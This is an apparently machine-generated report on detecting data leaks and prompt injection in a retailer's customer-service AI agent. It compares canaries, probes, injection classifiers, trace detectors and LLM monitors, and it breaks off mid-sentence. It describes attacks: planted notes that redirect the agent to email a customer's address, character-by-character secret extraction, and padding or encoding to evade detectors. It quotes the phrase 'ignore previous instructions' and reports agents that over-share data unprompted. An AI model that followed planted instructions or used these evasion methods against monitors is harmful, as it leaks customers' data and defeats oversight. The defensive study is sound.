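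Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested canaries for passwords and access keys. Searching for planted keys caught 30% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. That result is compatible with an FPR of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 90 false alarms a day on the retailer's 30,000 calls. The real rate should be far lower, because an unusual fake name rarely appears by chance. False alarms are most likely when an employee tests the agent on a fake customer or asks it to email everyone with a delayed order.

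The low recall follows from how canaries work. If an attacker picks one item at random from m real ones and k canaries, and the detector misses a leaked canary with probability β, then

probability of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real password and one canary, this is close to half. Customer databases are much larger. If the retailer has a million customers and plants 100 fake ones, an attacker who takes a single random record has about a 0.01% chance of hitting a canary. To raise that to 30%, the retailer would need almost 430,000 fake customers. But an attacker who takes 10,000 random records has about a 63% chance of hitting at least one canary. Canaries therefore help detect bulk theft, but they are nearly useless against an impersonator who wants one person's address.

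Canaries also fail if the attacker can recognise them. Chauhan and Revankar generate fake keys from the letter patterns of real ones, but note that an attacker can still avoid them if something in the text shows which key a real tool uses. A fake customer with no orders would also be easy to spot. A search for exact strings also misses a canary that the agent has translated or encoded.

NeuroTaint avoids the problem of database size by marking every tool output with random codes. The codes would reveal an agent that copies a whole record into an email, but not one that copies a single field. A marked record has a rightful recipient, so the detector still has to check the destination.

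### Inside the model and across a conversation

Chauhan and Revankar combined canaries with two other detectors. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations before the model writes anything. The probe looks for signs that the model is using a password at all, even if the attacker has told the agent to encode it. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and an FPR of 1.5%. It caught 88% of attacks in a broader mix.

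The other detector adds up leakage over a conversation. An attacker who extracts one character of a password per message may never trigger a check on single messages. A trained model therefore estimates how many bits of information about the secret each answer gives away, and the system blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10. The estimate for a single answer cannot exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so it takes at least three answers to reach the limit.

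| Detector | Slow leaks caught, out of 50 conversations |
|---|---|
| Search for the secret itself | 0% |
| Canaries | 6% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, on each message | 12% |
| Running total | 90% |

The conversations were artificial, and every one contained an attack. The paper reports no false blocks for the running total, but the retailer can't use that result to estimate how often the method would block a harmless conversation. The missed attacks ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new session.

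On single-message attacks, all three detectors together caught 94%, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. Without the probe, which the retailer couldn't use on a model it reaches only through a supplier's interface, they caught 71%, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. It is unclear how the remaining two detectors caught that many, because canaries alone caught 30% and the running total can't reach 10 bits in one message.

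None of these tests covered tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend applying both canaries and running totals to each call's arguments before the agent makes the call.

The probe would be the hardest of the three to adapt to personal data. An agent rarely needs to read out a password, so signs that it is about to do so are suspicious. But the retailer's agent routinely uses customers' addresses, and a probe that detected this would fire in most sessions. The probe would instead have to detect that the agent was using the data for the wrong person, which Chauhan and Revankar didn't test.

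Running totals fit personal data better, because several facts that look harmless separately can identify someone together. Picking one customer out of a million takes about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000). A postcode shared by 50 customers provides about 14 bits, and a first name shared by one in 100 provides nearly 7. The two together are usually enough to identify the customer, if names and postcodes are unrelated.

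The retailer could start by counting the customers whose data each recipient has received, and the fields sent about each customer, which is simpler than using a trained estimator. It should leave out data sent to the customer it describes, or ordinary service would use up the limit. Keeping each recipient's count over several days, instead of per session, would stop an attacker from resetting it by starting a new chat.

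### Designs that enforce the rules

A tracker that searches for matches can miss some. Another approach is to build the agent so that planted text can't determine the agent's actions and restricted data can't reach the wrong recipient. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, splits the agent's work between two language models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the data that the tools return. It writes a short program, such as "look up the record, fetch the tracking page, extract the delivery date, email it to the address on the record". A second model, which has no tools, extracts the date from the tracking page.

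A note planted on the page might make the second model return the wrong date, but it can't add another email to the program, which is already written. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the software that runs the program also tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags before each tool call. The tags stay attached no matter how the second model rewords the data, because the software tracks which values went into each result rather than matching text.

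*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo at "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in performance. It tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code for data it can't see, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns, which the test provided.

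Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured security, in a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. The 12.9% average comes mostly from GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). CaMeL had little to prevent in the newest models, since these attacks succeeded in only 1.5% of tests on Fable 5 and 0.0% on GPT-5.5 without any protection. These low rates don't make the models safe, because attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model it tested.

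The remaining 0.2% came from labels lost between agents. In a demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the instruction in it, in its request to a messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

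These tests ran with CaMeL's rules about permitted readers switched off, because the results would have depended on which rules Peters-Gill and colleagues chose. They therefore measure only the drawbacks of protecting the agent's plan. The retailer would also need the reader rules, and legitimate calls that broke a badly written rule would be a further drawback.

The figures for FIDES are older. Costa and colleagues claim that it stops every attack in AgentDojo with the right policies, but concede that it remains vulnerable to practical attacks without policy checks. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%. With them on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent whose labels spread to the whole conversation when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Neither comparison is with an unprotected agent, so these gains don't show that adding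 FIDES to one makes it more useful.

Supporters of enforcement argue that detectors give no guarantee, since an attacker needs only one phrasing that gets through. Cai and colleagues argue that rules about paths between tools can't distinguish a harmful flow from a harmless one on the same path. NeuroTaint needs no change to how the agent works and adds about a quarter of a second of checking per run. It examines sessions after they finish, though, so it can report a leak but not prevent it. The retailer could run the faster exact and normalised tests before each call and leave the slower ones for later review.

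If the 13.4-point loss carried over to the retailer, about 1,340 customers a day would go without an answer, compared with a limit of ten false blocks. The loss would probably be smaller, because most parcel complaints need the same few steps. The retailer's engineers could write and test programs for those steps once, instead of having a model plan each session. Employees could handle unusual requests.

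Enforcement also depends on who counts as trusted. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, and their standard checks cover tool calls but not answers to the user. An impersonator in the retailer's chat would count as a trusted user, and the agent could give him Dana's address without breaking a rule. So the retailer would have to check the person in the chat as it checks any other recipient.

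## Detecting a hijacked agent from what it reads and does

The tracker would block the email to the "redelivery desk" because that recipient has no right to Dana's address. The retailer can also look for signs that someone has hijacked the agent. An injection classifier checks each tool output, such as the courier's tracking page, for planted instructions before the agent uses it. A trace detector scores the record of the agent's tool calls, which here would show a customer lookup, a web request and several emails. A monitor is a language model that judges whether each action serves the user's request, and emailing a redelivery desk that Dana never mentioned probably doesn't.

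All three look for a cause of leaks, not for personal data, so they can miss leaks that have a different cause.

| What happens at the retailer | Injection classifier | Trace detector | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted note makes the agent email Dana's address to a stranger | Can catch the note | Can catch it if the calls form an unusual pattern | Can catch the email |
| The agent emails the courier Dana's complete record unprompted | Finds no planted instruction | Finds the same calls as in an ordinary delivery | Can catch it only if its instructions cover over-sharing |
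| An impersonator asks for Dana's address | Finds nothing wrong with the customer record | Finds an ordinary lookup | Finds an action that serves the request of the person in the chat |

Over-sharing is a large gap for classifiers that search for planted instructions, because an agent can leak data when there are none to find. In the stress test by Goel and Gurevych, which involved no attacker, 12 of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. The scenarios cover three mistakes: copying private items that sit next to the ones the task needs, sending too much in response to a vague request, and sending content to someone who shouldn't have it.

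### What an injection classifier does

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that Meta released to detect injections. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents more robust to injections, uses the classifier to score each new tool output separately. If the score indicates an injection, software replaces the whole output with a notice that it has omitted the data. At the retailer, one suspicious line in a customer's delivery notes would therefore hide the entire customer record from the agent.

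The first version of Prompt Guard was designed to detect any attempt to redirect an agent. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that this caused too many false alarms, because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. For example, "Cancel the order and send the refund to my other card" could be an attack or an ordinary request. The second version targets only explicit tricks, such as "ignore previous instructions" or text that imitates the system's own messages. A planted note containing a polite request to confirm an address with a redelivery desk uses neither trick, so it may go undetected.

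The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's private English test set at a false positive rate of 1%, while its predecessor detected 21.2% at the same rate. The predecessor had a slightly higher AUROC (0.987 against 0.98), which is another reason not to choose a detector by AUROC.

Classifiers can also mistake ordinary words for attacks. Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that a classifier from ProtectAI flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" because it gave too much weight to "ignore". They wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, and the four openly available classifiers they tested labeled fewer than 60% correctly. A retailer's customers often use such words, for example when they ask the agent to ignore an earlier email.

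Li and Liu reduced this problem in their own classifier, InjecGuard. After a first round of training, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the classifier.

### Fifteen classifiers on an agent's tool outputs

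Most tests of these classifiers use prompts, emails or documents, whereas an agent's tools often return database records and short confirmations. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen classifiers on such outputs in October 2026. (This is a different Liu from the one who worked on InjecGuard.)

To measure false alarms, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Liu ran those calls with no language model and no attacker, and recorded 339 outputs. Liu used the same method to record 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks in τ-bench, which is closer to this report's example because it simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

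To create the attacks, Liu planted instructions in the simulated data, repeated the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. Searching for the planted text would have missed some attacks because AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long text. In τ-bench, Liu put the instructions in product names, which an outside seller could write on a real marketplace.

The table shows seven of the fifteen classifiers. The first two columns of figures give the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm at the classifier's default threshold. The last three give recall at an FPR of 1% per output. BIPIA is an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

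| Classifier | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
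| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. Because most tasks need several outputs, it would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. The same classifier flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so a test on ordinary text would have made it look safe to use.

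PIGuard appears to be InjecGuard under a new name, since Liu got identical scores from the two on every input. It had extra training to keep trigger words alone from setting it off, but it still raised false alarms on tool outputs. For example, it gave its highest possible score to a message that said only "Password updated."

PIGuard also had the best recall on BIPIA but one of the worst on AgentDojo. Recall on one benchmark was generally a poor guide to recall on another. Liu compared the classifiers' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For recall, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. The ranking by false alarms was much more stable, with a τ of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. The retailer can therefore use a quick test on harmless outputs to rule out the classifiers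 that raise the most false alarms, but it shouldn't assume that a high published recall will carry over.

Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, but its recall of 82.2% and its zero false alarms on AgentDojo come from different thresholds. At the threshold that gave 82.2% recall, it would flag about 1% of harmless outputs. The τ-bench tasks average 2.3 outputs each, so if the retailer's sessions were similar, false alarms would affect up to about 230 of its 10,000 daily customers.

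At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs stopped 1.6% of the τ-bench tasks, which would be 160 customers a day. Prompt Guard 2 and Wolf Defender stopped none of the 675 tasks, but their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or 44 customers a day. The retailer's limit is ten false blocks a day. These results are good enough to consider holding flagged outputs for review, but not to justify blocking them automatically.

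### Why the training data matters so much

Liu searched the published training data of two classifiers for text from the benchmarks. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including complete emails and tables. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were among them, but the test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of text.

Training on an attack's wording helped much less. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts without a tool output around them. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. As far as Liu could find, Horizon-Labs had not trained on any of the benchmarks' attacks, but it had trained on documents and tool responses with other instructions planted in them.

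Liu concludes that a classifier works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. The comparison within τ-bench is good evidence that familiar wording isn't enough. The explanation for Horizon-Labs' success is less certain, because that classifier differs from the others in more than its training data. Liu's search also could find only exact copies, which adds to the uncertainty.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* by changing the training data but not the classifier. They trained probes, which read a model's internal activations, on AgentDojo sessions from six open models. Probes for injections usually learn to separate the moment just after an agent has read an attack from other moments in attacked sessions. Those moments also differ in their position in the conversation and the lengths of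 the texts, and a simple model given only that information separated them with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath added two types of harmless examples to the training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the attack, and a "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added attacks without the special formatting. The table gives the median share of harmless test cases that the probes flagged at the default threshold, for applications in the training data.

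| Harmless test case | Usual training data | With the added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 95% | 11% |
| Instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop | 81% | 33% |

The new probes got no training examples of the last type, but they raised fewer false alarms on it too. They also raised fewer false alarms in applications outside the training data, but there, at the default threshold, they caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, down from 89%.

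The same training data also helped a simple text classifier, which doesn't need access to activations. In familiar applications, it flagged 4% of look-alikes, down from 81%. For its own classifier, the retailer could record a parcel complaint with a planted note on the tracking page, the same complaint without the note, and a version where the page says "please leave the parcel with a neighbour". That instruction is harmless because it is meant for the driver.

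Formatting can also cause false alarms when the retailer uses the classifier. Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and passed only the values to PIGuard. At the default threshold, this reduced PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of recall. But at an FPR of 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3% of attacks, because it had learned to recognise the wrong kind of text, which cleaner formatting can't fix.

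All of Liu's attacks were static, meaning they came from public templates and nobody adapted them to the classifier. An attacker who could test different wordings against the classifier would evade it more often, so the retailer should treat the recall figures as upper limits. The false-alarm figures don't depend on the attacker.

### Scoring the record of tool calls

A trace detector looks at what the agent did after reading a text, so the text need not contain a recognisable attack phrase. Abbasi and colleagues tested several of these detectors in their October 2026 study. One of the simplest uses ten measures of behaviour, such as the number of calls, the variety of tools and the length of the tools' outputs, along with counts of how often the agent called each tool. A logistic regression combines these numbers into one score by giving each a weight and adding them up.

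The researchers trained this detector on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical settings. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions, with an AUROC of 0.879.

When 2% of sessions are attacks, the formula gives this detector a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each real one. At the retailer's assumed rate of one attack per 1,000 sessions, precision would be 0.4%. A more complex model that used the order of the calls had an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 23.8% at the 2% rate.

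Precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The simpler detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard negatives. A vendor could therefore triple its advertised precision by leaving hard negatives out of the test.

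Attackers may also be able to control part of the score. In AgentDrift, short tool outputs are a sign of an attack, probably because of how the language model that generated the data wrote them. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the simpler detector and from 68% to 0% for the more complex one. They didn't check whether an agent would still follow the longer instructions, but adding text to a web page or a product review is easy.

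### New tools and new benchmarks

A trace detector can also fail when the agent gets new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measure this risk with tool coverage:

tool coverage = test calls to tools that appeared in the training data / all test calls

The training data here means the harmless training sessions. Suppose half of the retailer's tool calls are emails, and its engineers rename the email tool. Coverage falls from 100% to 50%, even though the agent works exactly as before.

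Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of more and more tools from detectors they had already trained. The rankings eventually reversed.

| Detector | AUROC at 100% coverage | AUROC at 0% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Order of calls and behaviour | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Behaviour alone | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The detectors' ranking changed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so a buyer who chose the best detector in a test with familiar tools could have the worst one after replacing half of those tools.

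The failure comes from inputs that were absent or rare in the detectors' training data. The detector that uses the order of calls represents every unfamiliar tool with the same code, which never appeared in training. The detector that counts tools records zero calls to every tool from its training data, which rarely happened in training and pushes the score towards "attack". At zero coverage, the false positive rate of the order-based detector rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

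A simple change to training fixes most of this problem. When Abbasi and colleagues hid a random 20% of tool names during training, the order-based detector learned to handle unfamiliar tools, and its FPR stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. Its performance with familiar tools didn't suffer, but its AUROC still fell to 0.794 at zero coverage.

Moving a detector to a new benchmark caused a more serious failure. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded AgentDojo sessions, where their AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the sessions do contain signs of an attack that a detector can learn.

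The detectors had probably learned shortcuts from how each benchmark was made, and these would not help against a real attacker. One detector that used all the text in a session had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. The text "2026" was a strong sign of a harmless session, appearing in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, searching for five fixed attack phrases gave an AUROC of 0.998.

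The study tests transfer between only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. The benchmarks have different tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful attack, so the study can't show which difference caused the failure. A detector trained on more varied data might transfer better. The retailer still has no reason to trust a trace detector on its own sessions until it has tested the detector on them.

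### Asking whether an action serves the request

AlignmentCheck, the monitor in Meta's LlamaFirewall, needs no training on attacks. After each action, it prompts a language model with the user's original request, the agent's earlier steps and the latest action to check whether that action pursues a goal the user didn't set. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks an agent to visit two colleagues' websites and send them feedback. AlignmentCheck allows the visit to the first colleague's site but flags a visit to a third site that the user never mentioned.

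AlignmentCheck doesn't receive tool outputs, which makes it harder for text planted in them to manipulate the monitor. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that this is still possible, because the agent may repeat the planted text in its reasoning.

They tested AlignmentCheck and Prompt Guard 2 on recorded AgentDojo sessions from ten older models. Stopping every flagged session would have had these effects:

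| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck prevented more attacks than Prompt Guard 2, but it also cut the share of tasks that the agents completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, a loss of about one in ten. At that rate, the retailer would fail about 1,000 customers a day. On Meta's own benchmark, AlignmentCheck had a false positive rate of only 2.5%. It also needs a large model, because smaller ones raised too many false alarms.

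Abbasi and colleagues tested the released AlignmentCheck prompt with two other language models. With Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, far above the detectors they trained on AgentDrift. This result may somewhat overstate the prompt's performance, because Meta evaluated it on AgentDojo and could have adjusted it for that benchmark. Even so, judging whether an action serves the request seems to carry over to new settings better than recognising patterns from one benchmark.

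A high AUROC didn't solve the problem of rare attacks here either. The released rule flags a session if the monitor flags any step. The table shows how this rule performed, with precision calculated for an attack rate of 2%.

| Monitor's language model and benchmark | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
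| Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The newer model greatly reduced false alarms on AgentDojo but not on AgentDrift. Even its better result would give the retailer about 380 false alarms and nine real alerts a day, a precision of 2%, which is more than reviewers with time for 24 alerts a day could check.

Giving a language model the user's request doesn't guarantee better results. Liu asked two small, older models whether a tool output tried to make the agent do something the user hadn't requested. At a false positive rate of 1%, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised classifiers caught. A larger model or a different question might give better results.

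Some systems instead try to identify which text caused an action. This risks false alarms because an agent's legitimate actions also depend on what it reads. The retailer's agent, for example, must read the tracking page before it can email a new delivery date. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a score that uses this approach on 48 unauthorised actions for each of two models. At thresholds that flagged no legitimate action, the score caught only 12 of the 48 with a Llama model and 18 with a Gemma model. Another system, AgentWatcher, finds the most influential text and uses a language model to judge it. On 200 test inputs, it cut the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but also cut the task completion rate from 60% to 28%.

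Of the three types of detector, a monitor is the easiest to extend to over-sharing, because the retailer can change its instructions. AlignmentCheck's released prompt instructs the language model to accept any action related to the user's request and, when in doubt, not to flag it. Emailing the courier Dana's complete record is related to her missing parcel, so the monitor would probably accept it. The retailer could add a rule that each recipient should get only what it needs. The monitor's input would then have to include what the courier needs and whose data the email contains, which the tracker could provide. The stricter rule would probably also cause more false alarms.

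### What to ask a vendor

The failures in these studies suggest what the retailer should ask a vendor to show before buying a detector.

| Ask to see | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| How many of your agent's harmless sessions the detector would stop | The vendor counts false alarms only on emails, web pages or prompts |
| Recall and FPR at one threshold, chosen before the test | The two figures come from different thresholds |
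| Precision at your estimated attack rate, with a description of the harmless sessions | Attacks make up a large share of the test, or none of the harmless sessions resemble attacks |
| The sources of the training data | The test data came from the same benchmark or the same generator |
| Results after the agent's tools change | Every tool in the test also appeared in training |
| A comparison with a very simple detector, such as a search for fixed phrases | The simple detector does about as well |
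| Results against attackers who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it | Every attack came from a public template |

The retailer can do the first test itself with Liu's method. Its engineers would write down the correct tool calls for a range of common complaints, run them on a copy of the company's systems with no planted text and pass the outputs to the detector. Testing a trace detector or a monitor would require recordings of complete agent sessions instead. The examples should include cancellations, refunds to another card and delivery instructions, because a detector could easily mistake these harmless requests for attacks.

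The retailer should also test a session in which there is no attacker but the agent emails the courier a complete customer record. If the detector misses this leak, it may still be worth buying as protection against hijacking, but the retailer will need a separate check on what the agent sends each recipient.

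## Setting the threshold on your own traffic

The retailer has to use recordings of its own agent to find the threshold score for holding or blocking a call. Its harmless traffic will score differently from the vendor's test data, so it can't rely on the vendor's figures to set the threshold, even if they are accurate. Hsu and Berlin gave the same warning about the thresholds they set on WildChat. In the worked example, an invented detector gives every outbound call a score from 0 to 1.

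### Recording and replaying sessions

The retailer starts by recording complete sessions for 30 days, including every tool output and the content and recipient of every outbound call. A month covers weekends and probably a sale, when customers ask for different things. The recordings contain the data the retailer is trying to protect, so only a few employees should have access to them.

An engineer can then replay the sessions, which means running a detector over the recordings as if they were live and counting what it flags. Speakeasy's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a product that checks agents' sessions, describes this for language-model judges that follow a company's written instructions. Reviewers mark the judge's result for each replayed session as correct, a false positive or a miss. The product keeps these marks, so a company that rewords its instructions can test the new wording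 against them. After many rewordings, the instructions may fit those sessions too closely, so the company also needs to test them on sessions it hasn't used to revise the wording.

A replay is misleading unless the detector gets the same input as in live use. *Data Protection & Guardrails*, the documentation for a security gateway called AgentWatch, describes a customer whose injection classifier blocked 5 of 33 calls made right after a tool result. The blocked texts included a list of hospitals and a style guide, and the same texts passed all three times when the customer sent them alone. In live use, the software had joined each tool result to the earlier messages and scored them together, so a replay of the tool results alone would not have reproduced the blocks.

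A replay also can't show what happens after a false block. A live agent might reword the email and try again, which could trigger a second alarm, but the recorded session continues as if nothing had been blocked.

### Labelling the calls

Labellers need a written definition of a violation, such as the retailer's table of permitted flows with a verdict for each disputed flow. Two people should label the same calls separately, without seeing the detector's scores, which might influence their labels. A third person settles disagreements, and the retailer amends the definition if its wording caused the disagreement.

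Overall agreement between labellers is a poor measure of how well the definition of a violation works, because nearly all calls are obviously fine. Suppose two labellers read 1,000 calls, both mark the same 12 as violations, and disagree about 8 others. They agree on 99.2% of all calls but on only 12 of the 20 that either of them marked. With that much disagreement, the definition needs more work.

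The labellers can read all the recorded calls with scores near the top of the scale and a random sample of the rest, because a call with a very low score can't become a false alarm at any threshold the retailer would use. They should label attacks and over-sharing separately. If they marked an over-shared customer record as harmless, a correct alert would count as a false alarm and the retailer would set its threshold too high.

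### Adding realistic attempts

The recordings probably contain some real attempts, but the retailer can't rely on finding them. If one call in 3,000 is an attempt, a random sample of 3,000 calls would contain about one. Engineers therefore have to stage attempts on a copy of the system with invented customers. They can plant notes on tracking pages, impersonate customers and tell the agent to reword or encode what it sends.

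The agent should make the resulting outbound calls. If engineers write them by hand, the detector might tell attempts from ordinary traffic by their formatting, much as one detector relied on the text "2026" in AgentDrift. The proportion of attacks doesn't need to match the real rate, because it affects neither recall nor FPR. Varying the attacks matters more, since 200 rewordings of one planted note mostly test a single attack.

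### Splitting the data by customer and time

The retailer needs one set of calls to choose the threshold and another to test it. A random split would put some emails to a customer in the first set and nearly identical ones in the second, so the test would not be fully independent of the data used to choose the threshold.

The retailer could instead choose the threshold using calls from half its customers over the first 20 days, then test it on calls from the other half over the last ten days. At 30,000 calls a day, that gives 300,000 calls for choosing the threshold and 150,000 for testing it. The other 450,000 go unused, but harmless traffic is easy to collect. The test uses later dates because email templates, couriers and customers' questions change, and the threshold has to keep working when they do. The engineers should also use some attack methods only in the test.

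### Reading off the threshold

Before looking at the scores, the retailer set limits on how many false alarms it would accept each day. The limit for blocking was 10, an FPR of about 0.03%. The limit for holds was 15 (0.05%), which one employee could review, and the limit for logging was 500 (1.7%).

The next table shows invented results for the first set of calls, with 400 staged attempts. The last two columns give the FPR and recall for a threshold at the bottom of each band.

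| Score | Harmless calls | Attempts | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 30 | 160 | 0.01% | 40% |
| 0.97–0.99 | 60 | 60 | 0.03% | 55% |
| 0.95–0.97 | 60 | 28 | 0.05% | 62% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 450 | 44 | 0.2% | 73% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 1,200 | 32 | 0.6% | 81% |
| 0.70–0.80 | 2,700 | 20 | 1.5% | 86% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 7,500 | 20 | 4% | 91% |
| 0.30–0.50 | 18,000 | 16 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.10–0.30 | 60,000 | 12 | 30% | 98% |
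| 0.00–0.10 | 210,000 | 8 | 100% | 100% |

To calculate the rates at each threshold, the retailer adds up the counts from the highest scores down to that threshold and divides by the total for each group. At a threshold of 0.97, for example, the detector flags 30 + 60 = 90 of the 300,000 harmless calls (0.03%) and 160 + 60 = 220 of the 400 attempts (55%). For each response, the retailer picks the lowest threshold that stays within the limit for that response. With ten real attempts a day, the results would be as follows.

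| Response | Threshold | Recall | FPR | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.70 | 86% | 1.5% | 450 | 8.6 | 2% |
| Hold | 0.95 | 62% | 0.05% | 15 | 6.2 | 29% |
| Block | 0.97 | 55% | 0.03% | 9 | 5.5 | 38% |

The figures in each row apply if the retailer uses only that response. If it blocked calls scoring 0.97 or higher and held those between 0.95 and 0.97, its employee would get only about seven holds a day. She would have time for more, so the retailer could lower the threshold for holds.

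Reviewing every call in the band from 0.90 to 0.95 would take nearly four extra hours a day and catch about one more leak. The band contains about 45 harmless calls and one leak attempt a day, so each call has about a 2% chance of being a leak. That is above the 1% break-even point for a hold under the earlier cost assumptions.

A threshold can't separate harmless calls from attacks when both score equally high. *Data Protection & Guardrails* reports that AgentWatch's injection classifier scored an ordinary ticket from Jira, a task tracker, at 1.000. The vendor responded by changing the classifier so that when it flags a tool result, it logs the finding instead of blocking the result.

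Sometimes changing the input works better than changing the threshold. The same classifier scored "permit BLD-2026-00417." at 0.983. When the software replaced the reference code with "ID" before scoring, the score fell to 0.000. The retailer's order numbers could cause the same problem.

### Testing the choice on new data

Suppose the retailer runs the detector on the second set, which has 200 new attempts, and keeps the blocking threshold at 0.97. The detector flags 54 of the 150,000 harmless calls (0.036%) and 98 of the attempts (49%). Both rates are worse than on the first set. This is common, because the threshold suited the first set and the second contains later traffic and unfamiliar attacks. The retailer should use the rates from the second set for planning.

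It would now expect about 11 false blocks a day, one more than its limit. It could accept that or raise the threshold. But if it uses the second set to pick a new threshold, it needs a third set to test that one. Aiming for 0.02% would have left some margin.

With 200 attempts, the recall estimate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. It also doesn't show how recall varies by attack method. A recall of 49% could mean that the detector catches nearly every exact copy of a customer record and almost no reworded ones, so the retailer should calculate recall separately for each method.

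### How much data a claim needs

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in live use. If its FPR is F and the n harmless calls are independent, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the highest FPR that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

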